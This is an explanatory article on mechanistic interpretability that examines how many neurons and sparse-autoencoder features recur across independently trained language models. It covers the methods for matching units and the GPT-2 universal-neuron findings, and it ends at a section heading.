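# How Many Neurons and Features Recur Across Independently Trained Language Models

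## Neurons, features and the claim that networks converge

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. These start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions improve. Training the same design twice from different random starts produces two models of about the same quality, but their weights look nothing alike when compared number by number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, want to know what the two models still have in common. If one model has a unit that becomes active on French text, the other may or may not have one too, and researchers want to know what share of all the units have such a counterpart.

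Researchers have asked how many neurons and dictionary features recur across independently trained language models. Neurons are parts of the model itself, whereas a separate network extracts dictionary features from the trained model's activity.

### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that runs through the stack the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one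 linear map and adds its output back through another. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of a feed-forward layer, given the normalised stream vector x, as

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. One neuron is one of those numbers. The activation of neuron j is

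a_j = σ(w_j · x + b_j)

where w_j, the neuron's input weights, is row j of W_in. The neuron's effect on the rest of the model is a_j times its output weights, column j of W_out, which the layer adds to the stream. In GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, σ is the GELU function, zΦ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. It is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z, so a neuron is strongly active when the stream vector points along its input weights and nearly silent when the vector points the other way. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 neurons in all.

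Because σ acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinates of the feed-forward layer are special in a way that those of the stream are not. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to compensate, leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect a given coordinate of the stream to mean anything in particular. The same compensation is not possible inside the feed-forward layer, because σ does not commute with a rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a "privileged basis" and reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a neuron has a meaning, and whether another network has the same neuron. A neuron's index is still arbitrary, since swapping two neurons together with their weights does not affect the model's behaviour, so a comparison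 needs a matching rule to find each neuron's counterpart.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, which complicates the search. These neurons are usually called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

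The best-known explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents many properties of its input ("features", in the broad sense), each as a direction in activation space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that if there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must take part in representing several. This leaves open how the network can work despite interference between overlapping directions.

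*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), answers this with a small example. Two features are each independently present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, and a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. Applying ReLU to h, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, reads out the first feature, and applying it to −h reads out the second. The readout is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 1%, this is one case in ten thousand, and the readout captures 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99%, of each feature's variance. A linear readout never captures more than half, however rare the features are. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, and a nonlinear operation filters out the interference. Elhage and colleagues found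 the same pattern in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks represented the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, using overlapping directions.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another reason that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, based on how language models are trained. Suppose a single on-off neuron tracks four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy)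 is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the ambiguous neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes in a real language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

On any of these accounts, two networks can represent exactly the same features and still have few matching neurons. Suppose one represents the features f as h = Wf and the other as h′ = W′f, with different directions in W and W′. Each neuron in the first network then mixes the features in its own way, and the second network may contain no neuron with the same mixture. A low recurrence rate for neurons (the share of them with a counterpart in the other model) could therefore mean either that the networks learned different features or that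 they represent the same features along different directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE, also called a dictionary, is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

with M usually far larger than the number of dimensions of x and most of the coefficients f_i equal to zero. The vector x may come from the residual stream, where there are no neurons to inspect, or from a feed-forward or attention layer.

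The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients, f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc), much as a feed-forward layer computes its neurons. A decoder then rebuilds the vector, x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec. A dictionary feature is one unit of this network, with an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), a direction (a column of W_dec) and an activation f_i on every token. Many papers call it a "latent" instead. Training leaves the language model frozen and adjusts only the SAE's weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between x and x̂.

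Without a further constraint the coefficients would not be sparse, and the kinds of SAE differ mainly in how they impose sparsity. The original method, used by Bricken and colleagues, takes ReLU for σ and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that this penalty falls when activations get smaller, even if the same features are active, so training pushes every activation below its proper size. The penalty could also be lowered by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder to match, so the method fixes the length of each direction at one. Under the TopK rule, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) present in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, so no penalty is needed.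 JumpReLU, proposed in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, while the loss penalises the number of active features (the L0 count) instead of the size of their activations. That count gives no gradient for learning the threshold, so training uses an estimate based on values very near the threshold.

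Suppose the encoder produces the values −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.4 for four features, before σ. ReLU keeps 0.2, 0.9 and 2.4. TopK with k = 2 keeps 0.9 and 2.4. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 keeps only 2.4. The choice of σ would therefore change which features count as present in the text, even with the same encoder.

There are several more variants:

- Gated SAEs decide whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and penalise only the decision.
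- BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so that some tokens can have more than others.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the vector without help from the rest.
- End-to-end SAEs aim to preserve the model's output predictions instead of the activation vector.
- Transcoders, a close relative, take a feed-forward layer's input and predict its output.

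Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public release of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, comes with a warning, reported by Shi and colleagues, that a total of 30 million units would not establish that there are 30 million features. Some units also die in training. Gao and colleagues count a unit as dead if it has not activated in ten million tokens, and they found that without precautions up to 90% of a dictionary's units died. Any recurrence rate for dictionary features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and on whether dead units are counted.

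### The universality claim

The idea that networks converge on the same units is older than SAEs and comes from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence for the third claim, universality, was chiefly that curve detectors had turned up in several image networks of different design, and they described this evidence as anecdotal.

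They also set a demanding standard of evidence. Two units can be highly correlated and still differ in an important way. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same pictures. Researchers would first have to characterise a feature, then show that this feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many models. For circuits, they would also have to show that the same weights connect the same features.

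Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) have since applied the claim to language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, as the hypothesis that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts. This differs slightly from what Olah and colleagues claimed, and Gurnee and colleagues name four possible meanings of universality, each a matter of degree. Functional universality means that two networks give the same output for the same input. Algorithmic universality means that they get there by the same steps, for example if transformers trained to sort always learn the same sorting method. Representational universality means that the same information is present, in whatever form, as when every network keeps track of a token's position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual components specialise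 in the same job, so that a neuron for French in one model has a counterpart in another.

Networks that agree in one sense may not agree in the others. Rotating the residual stream changes every coordinate but preserves behaviour and information, and *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* warns that similar behaviour on a task does not imply the same internal mechanism. Counting recurring neurons tests implementation universality, the narrowest of the four senses. Counting recurring dictionary features does too, with the reservation that a dictionary feature is a component of the SAE, and is also a component of the language model only if the SAE has found something that was already there.

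### What can differ between two inventories

To say that a unit recurs is to say that it survives some change, and studies differ a good deal in what they change.

| What differs | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network seed | The random numbers that fix the model's starting weights, and in some studies the order of its training text | The GPT-2 models of Gurnee and colleagues, five to each size |
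| Dictionary seed | The starting weights of the SAE; the language model stays the same | Two SAEs on one layer of one model |
| Dictionary design | Number of features, sparsity rule, layer | A Gated SAE against a JumpReLU SAE |
| Model size | Number of layers and width of the stream | Pythia-70m (6 layers, 512 dimensions) against Pythia-160m (12 layers, 768) |
| Architecture | The layout of the layers and the function σ | Models from two different families |
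| Tokenizer | How the text divides into tokens | A word that is one token in one model and two in another |
| Training text and procedure | What the model has seen, and any later fine-tuning | A base model against its instruction-tuned version |

Gurnee and colleagues chose to vary the network seed because they consider it the smallest possible change. If few neurons recur across seeds, even fewer should recur across model sizes or architectures, so the result gives a rough upper bound for those cases.

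Comparisons between published models rarely isolate one factor in the table. Lan and colleagues, for instance, pair Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. The models are different releases and only one has had instruction tuning, while their SAEs have 65,536 and 32,768 features and use the Gated and the JumpReLU rule respectively. Any of these differences could cause a mismatch. Tokenizers also limit which models can be compared in practice. Lan and colleagues match features by correlating their activations token by token, which requires both models to split the text at the same places, so they compare only models that share a tokenizer.

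Each language model gets its own SAE, so comparing dictionary features across two models also means comparing two separately trained dictionaries. If two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds already disagree about many features, then the same amount of disagreement between SAEs trained on different models is not evidence that the models differ. Neurons don't have this problem because they can be compared directly, without training a dictionary first.

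### Why recurrence matters

How researchers should spend their effort depends partly on whether a catalogue of units made for one model is useful for the next. Olah and colleagues imagined that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and then consult it. If universality mostly fails, they thought, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues similarly conclude that if every language model has different low-level details, working them out by hand makes less sense and the effort should go into automated methods. Lan and colleagues hope that techniques will also carry over between models, such as steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

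The other reason is that recurrence can serve as evidence when there is no independent list of a language model's true features to check against. Bricken and colleagues remain agnostic about whether models are in some basic sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. But they take recurrence across models as a sign that features "have some existence beyond individual models". Gurnee and colleagues use the same reasoning to choose which neurons to study, because they hypothesize that neurons that recur are more likely to have a single clear meaning.

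Shared units are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because two models can share a unit for uninteresting reasons. If both trained on the same text, a unit that tracks a common word pattern would appear in both whether or not it helps with prediction. Two SAEs with the same encoder, sparsity rule and loss are also biased toward decomposing a set of vectors in the same way, so their dictionary features could match even on a network that had learned nothing.

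## How two units are judged to be the same

Two separately trained models almost never contain exact copies of the same unit, so researchers have to decide how similar two units must be to count as the same. They usually run both models on the same text and check whether the two units are active on the same tokens. They can instead compare the units' weights, but this works only in some cases. Both methods take several steps, and the choices at each step affect the final percentage of matching units.

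### Correlating activations

The procedure starts with a text of N tokens. Both models process it, and the researcher records every unit's activation at every token, so that each unit becomes a list of N numbers. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The similarity of unit i in model A and unit j in model B is then the Pearson correlation of their two lists, v_i and v_j:

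ρ_ij = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here E is the average over all tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared neurons across image classifiers by correlating their activations. They chose correlation because it ignores scale, so a neuron that is always twice as active as its counterpart still correlates with it perfectly. To check whether this linear measure missed much, they repeated the matching with mutual information, which picks up any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

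But correlations depend on the text. A unit that responds only to Korean doesn't activate on an English corpus, so that corpus can't show whether the unit has a counterpart. The two models must also share a tokenizer, unless researchers first align their tokenizers. Finally, correlation favours simple units. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to dictionary features and notes that pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to single tokens. Two features for a more abstract pattern can share a theme but activate most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation.

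### Choosing partners

The correlations form a table with a row for each unit of A and a column for each unit of B. Li and colleagues, who had trained four networks of the AlexNet design from different random starts, chose partners from this table in two ways. Best-match takes the highest value in each row, so several units of A can end up with the same partner in B. One-to-one matching gives every unit its own partner and picks the assignment π with the highest total:

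maximise Σ_i ρ_i,π(i) over all one-to-one assignments π

The number of ways to pair two equal-sized sets of units one-to-one grows from six for sets of three to about 3.6 million for sets of ten. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses it to match dictionary features.

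Suppose that each model has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Best-match from A pairs A1 with B1 (correlation 0.9), A2 also with B1 (0.8), and A3 with B3 (0.4). If a match requires a correlation of at least 0.7, two of A's three neurons recur. One-to-one matching chooses the assignment with the highest total correlation, which pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), A2 with B2 (0.3), and A3 with B3 (0.4), for a total of 1.6. The next-best assignment pairs A2 with B1 instead and totals 1.4. Only A1 now passes the threshold, because A2 is paired with B2 rather than B1.

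Best-match also depends on which model it starts from. Starting from B, the neurons' best partners have correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, so only one of the three neurons recurs. Wang and colleagues point out this asymmetry in their own measure and report results in both directions.

The better rule depends on what should count as a difference. Li and colleagues imagine one network that represents human faces with six units and another that uses five. One-to-one matching leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner, whereas best-match can find a good partner for all six. Best-match is more sensible for checking whether the second network has anything like a given unit, but the extra unit is a real difference if the aim is to check whether both networks have the same set of units. The choice matters for language models too, because Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates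 among the neurons that recur.

### Thresholds and the rotation baseline

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold above which a neuron counts as universal. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.35 raises the best-match count from two to three and the one-to-one count from one to two. Raising it to 0.85 leaves one match under either rule. Some studies therefore repeat their counts at several thresholds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), for example, uses 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that a stricter threshold lowered the share of recurring features for every kind of SAE they tried, but did not change how the kinds ranked. Comparisons within a study may therefore be more reliable than the percentages themselves.

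Another problem is that the best of many candidates will look fairly good even if none of them is a true counterpart. A neuron in the medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 candidates in each of the other models. Gurnee and colleagues estimate how good a match to expect anyway by scrambling the other model's neurons. They collect the activations of all neurons in one layer into a matrix V and multiply it by a random Gaussian matrix R, which acts approximately as a rotation. Each row of RV is a random mixture of the layer's neurons. The baseline ρ̄_ij is the correlation between neuron i and mixture j, and the excess correlation of neuron i is

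ϱ_i = (1/|M|) Σ_m [ max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij ]

where m runs over the set M of other models. The first maximum is over the neurons of model m, and the second is over the mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

Together, the mixtures contain essentially the same information as the neurons they come from. If a neuron in model A correlates as well with a mixture as with any single neuron in model B, B may contain the same information but has no particular neuron for it. A high excess correlation means that a single neuron in B matches the neuron in A better than a random mixture does. The reason for the match remains unknown, and the baseline does not remove pairs that recur only because both models trained on the same text.

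If the baseline is 0.25 for all three neurons of A, subtracting it from their best-match correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 leaves excess correlations of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.15. At an excess threshold of 0.5, two of the three neurons again count as matched under best-match. With a baseline of 0.35, only one would, because A2's excess correlation would drop to 0.45.

Wang and colleagues also set upper reference points, which they call skylines, for the similarity between two architectures. They repeat the comparison on two training runs of the same architecture, and again on two SAEs trained on the same model. These extra comparisons show how much agreement to expect when less has changed.

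### What to divide by

The last step is to turn the count into a rate. For neurons, this usually means dividing by all the neurons of one model. For dictionaries, papers differ on which features to count, since some may be dead or faulty. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides by all features unless it marks a figure as "live-only". *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive only if its encoder vector and its direction have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Lan and colleagues also discard features that respond most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five top tokens have no keyword in common. This filtering raises their similarity scores considerably.

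If such a filter removed A3 from the example, best-match would find matches for both remaining neurons (100%), and one-to-one matching would find a match for one (50%). The same nine correlations can give rates of 33%, 50%, 67% or 100%, so a recurrence rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the matching rule, threshold and denominator.

With more than two training runs, researchers must also decide in how many of them a unit has to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues train 96 SAEs on the same model, choose one as the anchor and compare each of its features with the other N = 95 dictionaries. The estimated reappearance probability of feature i is

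p̂_i = (number of other SAEs whose best match for i has similarity of at least θ) / N

with θ = 0.7. A feature is stable if p̂_i is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Features in between are neither, so the two shares need not add up to 100%.

*Neighbor Crowding* also calls features stable or unstable, but its main experiments have only two other SAEs. A feature is stable if it has a match in both and unstable if it has a match in neither. The two papers' definitions give very different results for features that recur in only some runs. If the runs are independent, a feature that reappears in 80% of them has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of matching in both SAEs, but almost no chance of matching in 95% of 95 SAEs.

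### Comparing directions instead of activations

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can be matched without any text. Instead, researchers compare the directions of their features. The cosine similarity of two directions d and d′ is

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Chance matches are much less of a concern than with correlations. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size, and the highest cosine between one direction and 16,384 random ones is only about 0.14. Learned directions are not random and may cluster, but the most common threshold, 0.7, is far above this chance level.

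Studies turn these cosines into several different scores. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, match the two dictionaries one-to-one and report the average:

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max over π of Σ_i |cos(d_i, d′_π(i))|

The average similarity needs no threshold, but a value of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the features have perfect counterparts and the rest have none, or that every feature has a mediocre one. Taking the absolute value also counts opposite directions as a match, which is questionable for SAEs whose activations are never negative, because the two features then push the reconstruction in opposite directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* keeps the sign of the similarity.

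Paulo and Belrose set a stricter test, which uses the encoder as well, since two features with the same direction could still be active on different tokens. With all vectors scaled to length one, they run the Hungarian algorithm twice:

P_dec maximises tr(Pᵀ D₁ᵀ D₂), and P_enc maximises tr(Pᵀ E₁ E₂ᵀ)

Here P is a permutation matrix, which encodes a one-to-one assignment. The columns of D₁ and D₂ are the decoder directions, and the rows of E₁ and E₂ are the encoder vectors. The trace, tr, is the sum of the cosines of the matched pairs. A feature counts as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7.

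Dropping the final condition can greatly change the result. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, both on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of the features, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The two matchings can give the same poor partner when no better assignment is available. In another of the paper's comparisons, one feature was automatically described as relating to medical topics, and the partner given by both matchings as relating to mathematical expressions and code.

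Switching from best-match to one-to-one matching halved the count in the three-neuron example, but it has made much less difference for real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, and the intersection of the two sets of matched features was 97.8% of their union. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the proportion of shared features hardly changed. Evidently, most features don't have the same nearest neighbour as another feature.

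Two features can have similar directions but different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests these effects directly, using image data. It removes a feature from a layer, separately removes the matching feature found by another SAE, and compares the resulting changes in the network's output. The changes are often alike, but the cosine of the two directions is not enough to predict whether they will be. This test also requires the most computation, because the later layers have to run again for every feature removed.

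### Why directions do not carry over between networks

Cosine similarity makes sense for two SAEs on one network because both describe the same activation vectors in the same coordinates. Two separately trained networks do not share coordinates in this way, because rotating the residual stream does not affect a model's behaviour. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves this, and *ARO* (2026) explains that it is exact for transformers that use RMSNorm, a common way of rescaling the stream, provided that the same rotation applies from the token embeddings to the final prediction. Rotated versions of a model produce the same outputs, so training does not favour one over another on that basis, and two runs have no evident reason to settle on the same coordinates.

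Suppose the second network is a rotated copy of the first, so that an activation vector x in the first becomes Rx in the second. A dictionary feature with encoder vector e and direction d then becomes one with encoder vector Re and direction Rd. Its activation is the same on every token, because a rotation preserves dot products: (Re) · (Rx) = e · x. The correlation between the two features is therefore 1. But the cosine between d and Rd could be anything from −1 to 1, depending on R. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. In hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation makes almost every such cosine close to 0, so comparing directions would find almost no matches between the two networks, even though their features activate identically.

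The same problem affects neurons' input and output weights, which are also vectors in the residual stream. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined, because a vector of 512 numbers has no dot product with one of 768. Researchers who compare separately trained networks therefore usually match units by their activations.

Researchers could still use cosines if they could find the rotation between two networks' residual streams and undo it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, and that this rotation can be learned from a single batch of activations. This is still a hypothesis, based on experiments with small models up to Pythia-70m. The relation between two networks may also be more general than a rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers idealised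 networks in which any invertible linear map can relate the two streams. It shows that each coordinate in one network can then be an exact linear function of the other's coordinates without being a multiple of any single one.

### Comparing groups of units and whole spaces

A unit that matches no single unit in another network may still match a small group of them. Li and colleagues found that many neurons in their image networks had no good individual match. At a correlation threshold of 0.5, the share of unmatched neurons in layers one to five was 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75%. To look for group matches, they trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

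In the second layer, a sparse map predicted each neuron of one network from an average of 2.5 neurons of the other, with only slightly more error than a map fitted without the sparsity penalty (0.392 against 0.372). In the first layer, the average was 4.7 neurons. The maps for the three deeper layers predicted poorly even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. They also clustered the units of both networks into groups, which allows many-to-many matches. They concluded that networks learn units that span the same low-dimensional subspaces, but that the units within each subspace differ from one network to the next.

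Other methods compare entire layers. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat each neuron as a vector of its responses to a set of inputs, and a layer as the space that these vectors span. SVCCA, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, has two steps:

1. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each layer's activity varies most. Enough of them are kept to account for 99% of the variance, which discards mostly noise.
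2. Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the first layer's remaining directions and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on.

The score is the average of the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …:

ρ̄ = (1/min(m₁, m₂)) Σ_i ρ_i

where m₁ and m₂ are the sizes of the two layers. Raghu and colleagues demonstrated the method on two small networks trained on the same task from different random starts. The most active neurons of the two looked quite different, but the top SVCCA directions were almost identical up to sign.

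Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids coordinates altogether. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as a way of comparing brains and computational models through the distances between their responses to different stimuli. For each system, researchers compute the matrix

D_ij = ‖x_i − x_j‖

where x_i is the response to stimulus i, and then correlate the two matrices, often by rank. A rotation does not change distances, and the two systems can have different numbers of dimensions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls one of the most widely used measures for comparing neural networks, is likewise unaffected by rotation.

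Lan and colleagues apply SVCCA and RSA to dictionaries, using feature directions instead of responses to inputs. Both scores require the features to be in corresponding order, so Lan and colleagues first pair them by activation correlation. They then compare the result with the scores of many random pairings to see whether it could be due to chance. A high score means that the paired features are arranged similarly in both models. For instance, two features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The score does not measure how many features were paired.

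These scores don't measure how many units recur, and they can be high when none do. If one layer is an exact rotation of another, SVCCA and RSA both give a perfect score, because rotation preserves the space and all the distances in it. But Gurnee and colleagues use a randomly rotated layer as their baseline for neurons without true counterparts.

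## Neurons that recur across GPT-2 training runs

Gurnee and colleagues report that only 1–5% of a model's neurons have a close counterpart in models that differ from it only in the random seed. They mainly studied five GPT-2 small models (12 layers and 36,864 neurons each) and five GPT-2 medium models (24 layers and 98,304 neurons each), which a Stanford group had trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also ran the comparison on Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but was trained on the Pile.

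At each size, they took one model as the reference and correlated every one of its neurons with every neuron of the other four. For GPT-2 medium, there are about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons for each pair of models. Storing the activations on 100 million tokens would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept only running totals of each neuron's activation, its square, and its product with the activation of every neuron in the other model, and computed the correlations from these.

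In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. That is 1.27%, although the paper reports 1.23%. The share was 1.26% (roughly 460 neurons) in Pythia-160M and 4.16% (roughly 1,530 neurons) in GPT-2 small.

A neuron's best correlation hardly depends on which of the other four models it is compared with. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four values averaged 0.049 over all neurons in GPT-2 medium and 0.105 over those that passed the threshold. A neuron with a good match in one other run therefore usually has one in all of them. If each pair of runs shared different neurons by chance, the four values would vary much more.

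### What recurring neurons have in common

A neuron's best match in another network tends to be at a similar depth. Every neuron in every layer was a candidate, so this agreement is some evidence that the matches are real. It could also make larger studies easier to run, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only neighbouring layers in models for which a full comparison would take too much computation.

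Recurring neurons also have larger weights than the others in their layer. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights presumably helps prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Recurring neurons have a strongly negative input offset, which leaves them inactive on most tokens. The values they compute before the nonlinear function σ have high skew, meaning a long tail on one side, and high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variation. This pattern of rare, strong activity is what one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The other neurons typically have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution.

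Some of this contrast may come from using correlation as the measure. Correlation gives the most weight to the largest deviations, so two neurons that are inactive on almost all tokens and very active on the same few score highly even if their activations differ on the rest. Two neurons with bell-shaped activation distributions have to match across the whole text to reach the same score.

Another group of neurons stands out for not recurring. They are active on most tokens, lie mainly in the first quarter of the network, and have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities as low as about −0.8. When such a neuron is active, it subtracts roughly the direction it reads from the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues report that they do not understand this.

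### Neuron families

To find out what the recurring neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit. The score of a test is the share of the neuron's variance that the label accounts for:

1 − [(1 − β) · σ²(v | y = 0) + β · σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

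Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the label, β is the share of tokens labelled yes, and σ² is the variance. The score is 1 if the neuron has one fixed activation on all the yes tokens and another on all the no tokens. It is 0 if knowing the label does nothing to reduce the variance. The most common families were these:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they mostly occur (layers numbered from 0) |
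|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | Layers 0 and 1 |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Not reported separately |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is, whatever the words | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar | No particular depth |
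| Semantic | Topics, places, languages and kinds of document | Not reported |

Unigram neurons were the most common. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "on" with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space, and two neurons for the same word may respond to these variants differently. Alphabet neurons passed the threshold for 18 of the 26 letters.

A GPT-2 model starts by adding together a learned vector for the token and a learned vector for its position. Unigram and position neurons appear redundant because they repeat this information. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the token vectors are too small to contain everything the model needs about a word, and that the unigram neurons extend them.

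The semantic family includes neurons for places in Canada, in Japan and in Latin America, a neuron for medical text, and many neurons that activate on non-English text. Topics are hard to label automatically. The tests relied on the names of the Pile's subcollections and on hand-labelled topics from a statistical model, and they missed many neurons that a person could interpret. The families are therefore a partial classification, and there is no estimate of how many of the 1,253 neurons belong to each.

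Some of these families are better evidence of convergence than others. All the GPT-2 models had the same tokenizer and training text, so a neuron for one frequent token may recur only because that token is frequent. A neuron for places in Canada is better evidence because it has to group many different words. So is a previous-token neuron, because it depends on an attention layer to bring information from the previous position.

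### Roles read from the output weights

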